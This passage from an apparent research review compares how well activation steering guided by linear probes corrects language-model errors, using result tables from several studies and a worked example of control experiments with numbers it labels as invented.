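The researchers chose the layer using validation trials that the model had got wrong. The steering task used six pairs and 256 tokens of filler, so guessing among the six words would be 0.167 accurate. Besides steering towards the probe's target, they tested steering with a random vector of the same length and steering towards the correct word.

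| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired: probe's target, random, correct target | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.323 | 0.752 | 67%, 8%, 94% | 7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.323 | 0.693 | 65%, 7%, 88% | 21% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.487 | 0.760 | 63%, 3%, 96% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.472 | 29%, 6%, 54% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.320 | 0.415 | 31%, 5%, 94% | 36% |
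| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.247 | 0.287 | 10%, 2%, 18% | 14% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 0.887 | 0.907 | 38%, 4%, 100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.890 | 0.897 | 52%, 18%, 100% | 6% |

Accuracy rose on all eight models, by 0.168 on average (95% interval 0.066 to 0.280). The random direction corrected far fewer errors, so the gain did not come from perturbation alone. Accuracy also rose in all 12 repeat runs, which used three random seeds on each of four models: the two Pythia models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

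The correct-target control, which steers towards the correct word instead of the probe's word, helps to explain the failures. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the control repairs 94% of errors and steering towards the probe's word repairs 31%, so the probe often picks the wrong word. On DeepSeek-Coder, even the control repairs only 18%, so a better probe would hardly help at that layer. The researchers also checked their code by adding the correct word's output vector at the last layer, which repaired 99% to 100% of errors.

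The average doesn't show how much the benefit of steering depends on a model's starting accuracy. Steering turns 36% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's right answers wrong and corrects 31% of its wrong ones. It still helps because 68% of the answers were initially wrong. At the same rates, it would lower the accuracy of any model that started above 46%. The gain of 0.007 on Qwen2.5-14B amounts to about three of 400 test trials.

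### What could explain the different results

Errors are easier to correct in the task used by Ravulapalli and colleagues than in the one used by Roy and colleagues. The right answer is always in the prompt, so the model always has the fact it needs. Each answer is one word from a short list, so changing a single token is enough. Most importantly, the direction changes from trial to trial and points towards a particular word. Roy and colleagues used one direction for every question, although the right answers had nothing in common except being right.

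The choice of layer may matter too. All three studies chose layers by how well some measure separated the cases there, but only Ravulapalli and colleagues chose them using separate validation data and the model's failures. A second implementation, which kept the layer fixed, repaired 25% to 59% of errors on four Pythia models but at most 19% on four other small models. Even the correct target repaired only 13% to 38% of errors on those other four, so the problem was probably the layer rather than the probe.

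The strengths aren't comparable either. Ravulapalli and colleagues add a vector half as long as the activation. The largest TSV in the triage study has a length of 10, but Basu and colleagues don't report how long Qwen's activations are, so we can't tell whether that is large relative to them. Because the studies differ in many ways at once, nobody can yet tell which difference matters most. Running the trial-specific method on ordinary factual questions would help, but a probe would first need some way to propose an answer.

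### Outputting the probe's own answer

If the probe must predict the right word before steering can begin, the system could skip the steering and output that word. Steering is more accurate than this only if the model often keeps a right answer that the probe would have changed to a wrong one. This seems rare for Pythia-1.4B. Increasing the steering strength fourfold raised the model's accuracy only slightly, from 0.752 to 0.776, and left the share of right answers kept at 93%, as expected if the model at the lower strength already output the probe's word on most trials where the two had disagreed.

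Ravulapalli and colleagues don't report the probe's accuracy on the steering task, but their main experiment, which had eight pairs and less filler, gives some idea of it. When they varied the noun in the question, the probe for Pythia-1.4B picked the right word 71% of the time, while the model's accuracy was 26%. For OLMo-2-7B, the figures were 75% and 69%. The probe was less accurate than the model for Qwen2.5-7B (52% and 57%) and DeepSeek-Coder (21% and 27%). Replacing the model's answer with the probe's would therefore help a lot on Pythia-1.4B, help slightly on OLMo-2-7B, and do slight harm on the other two. The steering experiment still provides causal evidence, because it shows that these directions can change the model's answer.

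The researchers also tried putting the probe's answer into the prompt, just before the question. This raised accuracy by an average of 0.205 across six models and by 0.407 on DeepSeek-Coder. The DeepSeek-Coder result is hard to reconcile with a probe that finds the right word only about a fifth of the time, unless this test used a much better probe. The researchers did not keep records of individual trials, so the discrepancy is difficult to resolve.

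In the triage study, using the probe's classifications directly would have caught far more missed hazards than steering did. At layer 23, the probe classified 96.25% of the 400 cases correctly in cross-validation, so it made about 15 errors. Even if all 15 were hazards that Qwen had missed, the probe would have caught 64 of Qwen's 79 misses, compared with 19 for the best steering. Each case needs only a yes-or-no answer about whether there is a hazard, so an accurate probe's classification can replace Qwen's answer. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that sends cases to a person.

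### Multiple-choice questions

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, report both the steered accuracy and the probe's own accuracy. They train two probes on the same activation *h*. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. Each gives every option a score. Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to *h* that gives the prediction probe the same scores as the knowledge probe:

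*h*′ = *h* + *W*(*W*ᵀ*W*)⁻¹(*z*_know − *z*_pred)

Here *z*_know and *z*_pred are the two sets of scores, and the columns of *W* are the prediction probe's weight vectors, one for each option. Suppose there are two options, A and B, whose weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, so the part of the formula containing *W*ᵀ*W* drops out. If the prediction probe scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, while the knowledge probe scores them 0.3 and 1.4, KAPPA subtracts 1.7 along A's vector and adds 0.9 along B's. In the experiments, the researchers first multiply the knowledge scores by 10 or 30, which makes the overall change much larger.

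The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and the average over all twelve. The fixed direction is ordinary steering with a difference of means. BBQ-Age tests for age bias, and GSM8K is a multiple-choice version of the maths problems.

| Model and dataset | No steering | Fixed direction | KAPPA at six layers | Probe's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
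| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 62.3 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ-Age | 59.9 | 65.8 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 32.6 | 32.9 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 61.1 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBQ-Age | 83.2 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 47.8 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 50.3 |
| Average of all twelve | 58.6 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 68.3 |

KAPPA improved accuracy in all twelve cases, so steering can correct errors outside synthetic tasks. It also did much better than a fixed direction, which supports making the target depend on the question. But outputting the knowledge probe's answer would have raised accuracy by 9.7 points on average, compared with 5.0 for KAPPA. The probe was more accurate than the steered model in ten cases, equally accurate in one and 0.2 points less accurate in the other.

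Park and colleagues attribute the probe's lead to knowledge that the model has but doesn't use. Some of the lead may instead come from what the probe learned from its labelled examples. On the BBQ questions, "undetermined" is right about half the time, but Llama chose it in only 13% to 27% of cases. A probe trained on thousands of these questions can learn to favour that option. Giving the model a few worked examples, or fine-tuning it on the same labels, would show how much of the gain requires access to the activations.

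On four of the five knowledge datasets tested, the probe's accuracy was within 0.6 points of the model's. This matters for the team because its questions are factual, and KAPPA can correct an error only when the probe's answer is better than the model's.

When Park and colleagues removed the answer options and let Qwen write its answers freely, steering raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2% but lowered it on GSM8K from 91.6% to 90.7%. They give no intervals for these changes. On multiple-choice GSM8K, KAPPA at six layers raised accuracy from 47.8% to 49.2%, a small gain compared with letting the model write its answer freely, which raised accuracy to 91.6%.

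### Whether interpretability can be actionable

Basu and colleagues conclude that methods for interpreting a model's internals do not reliably lead to corrections. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, are more optimistic, partly because they define success more broadly. They call a finding about a model actionable if it guides a decision outside interpretability research, such as correcting an answer or sending a doubtful one to a person or a stronger model. By that definition, a probe that improves abstention is actionable even if steering along its direction corrects no errors.

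Their examples of direct corrections include editing a model's weights to change a stored fact. They also acknowledge that many lines of research lack decisive evidence that such methods beat the alternatives, and they cite a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods did. They recommend comparing any intervention with prompting and fine-tuning, and checking that it works in other settings and leaves unrelated abilities intact. The studies above mostly compare steering with other forms of steering or with no steering.

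### Controls for a correction claim

Suppose the team steers its 200 flagged answers, of which 120 are wrong and 80 are right. It repairs 30 and breaks 8, for a net gain of 22. Several controls, again with invented numbers, show how much that is worth:

| Treatment of the 200 flagged answers | Repaired | Broken | Right answers given | Wrong answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 0 | 0 | 80 | 120 |
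| Steer | 30 | 8 | 102 | 98 |
| Steer in a random direction | 14 | 12 | 82 | 118 |
| Steer towards the correct answer | 72 | 0 | 152 | 48 |
| Sample a new answer | 36 | 8 | 108 | 92 |
| Withhold | | | 0 | 0 |

The random direction should have the same length as the real one and act at the same layer and position. It repairs 14 answers, so nearly half of the 30 repairs might have happened with any change of that size. But its net gain is only 2, so the real direction seems to help. The team should average over several random directions, because a single one could be unusually good or bad.

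Steering towards the correct answer requires the reference answers, so it can't be part of a real system. It shows how much the method could achieve if the probe always chose the right target. In this example, it repairs 72 of the 120 errors, so choosing better targets could more than double the number of repairs, but the other 48 errors would need a different layer or method. If it had repaired almost none of them, improving the probe's choice of target would have been of little use.

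When the team counts the right answers that steering makes wrong, it has to cover every kind of answer the system would steer, including the benign cases in a study of hazards. If the system steers every answer, not just the flagged ones, the team also has to check the 620 right answers that the probe didn't flag. At the same 10% break rate, steering would make 62 of those wrong, nearly three times the net gain.

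Sampling a new answer needs no access to the activations, and in the example it does slightly better than steering. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* tests a version of this that generates up to eight new continuations at a suspicious point and picks one. More continuations and a looser threshold corrected more errors but also made more right answers wrong, so the team should tune these settings on its selection set too. The comparison also requires the same decoding method throughout. If the original answers came from sampling and the steered ones from greedy decoding, the team needs an unsteered greedy run to separate the effect of steering from that of the change in decoding.

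Withholding answers is the hardest control to beat when errors are very harmful. Steering gives users 102 right answers and 98 wrong ones, so it is better than withholding all 200 only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than 1.04 times the benefit of a right one.
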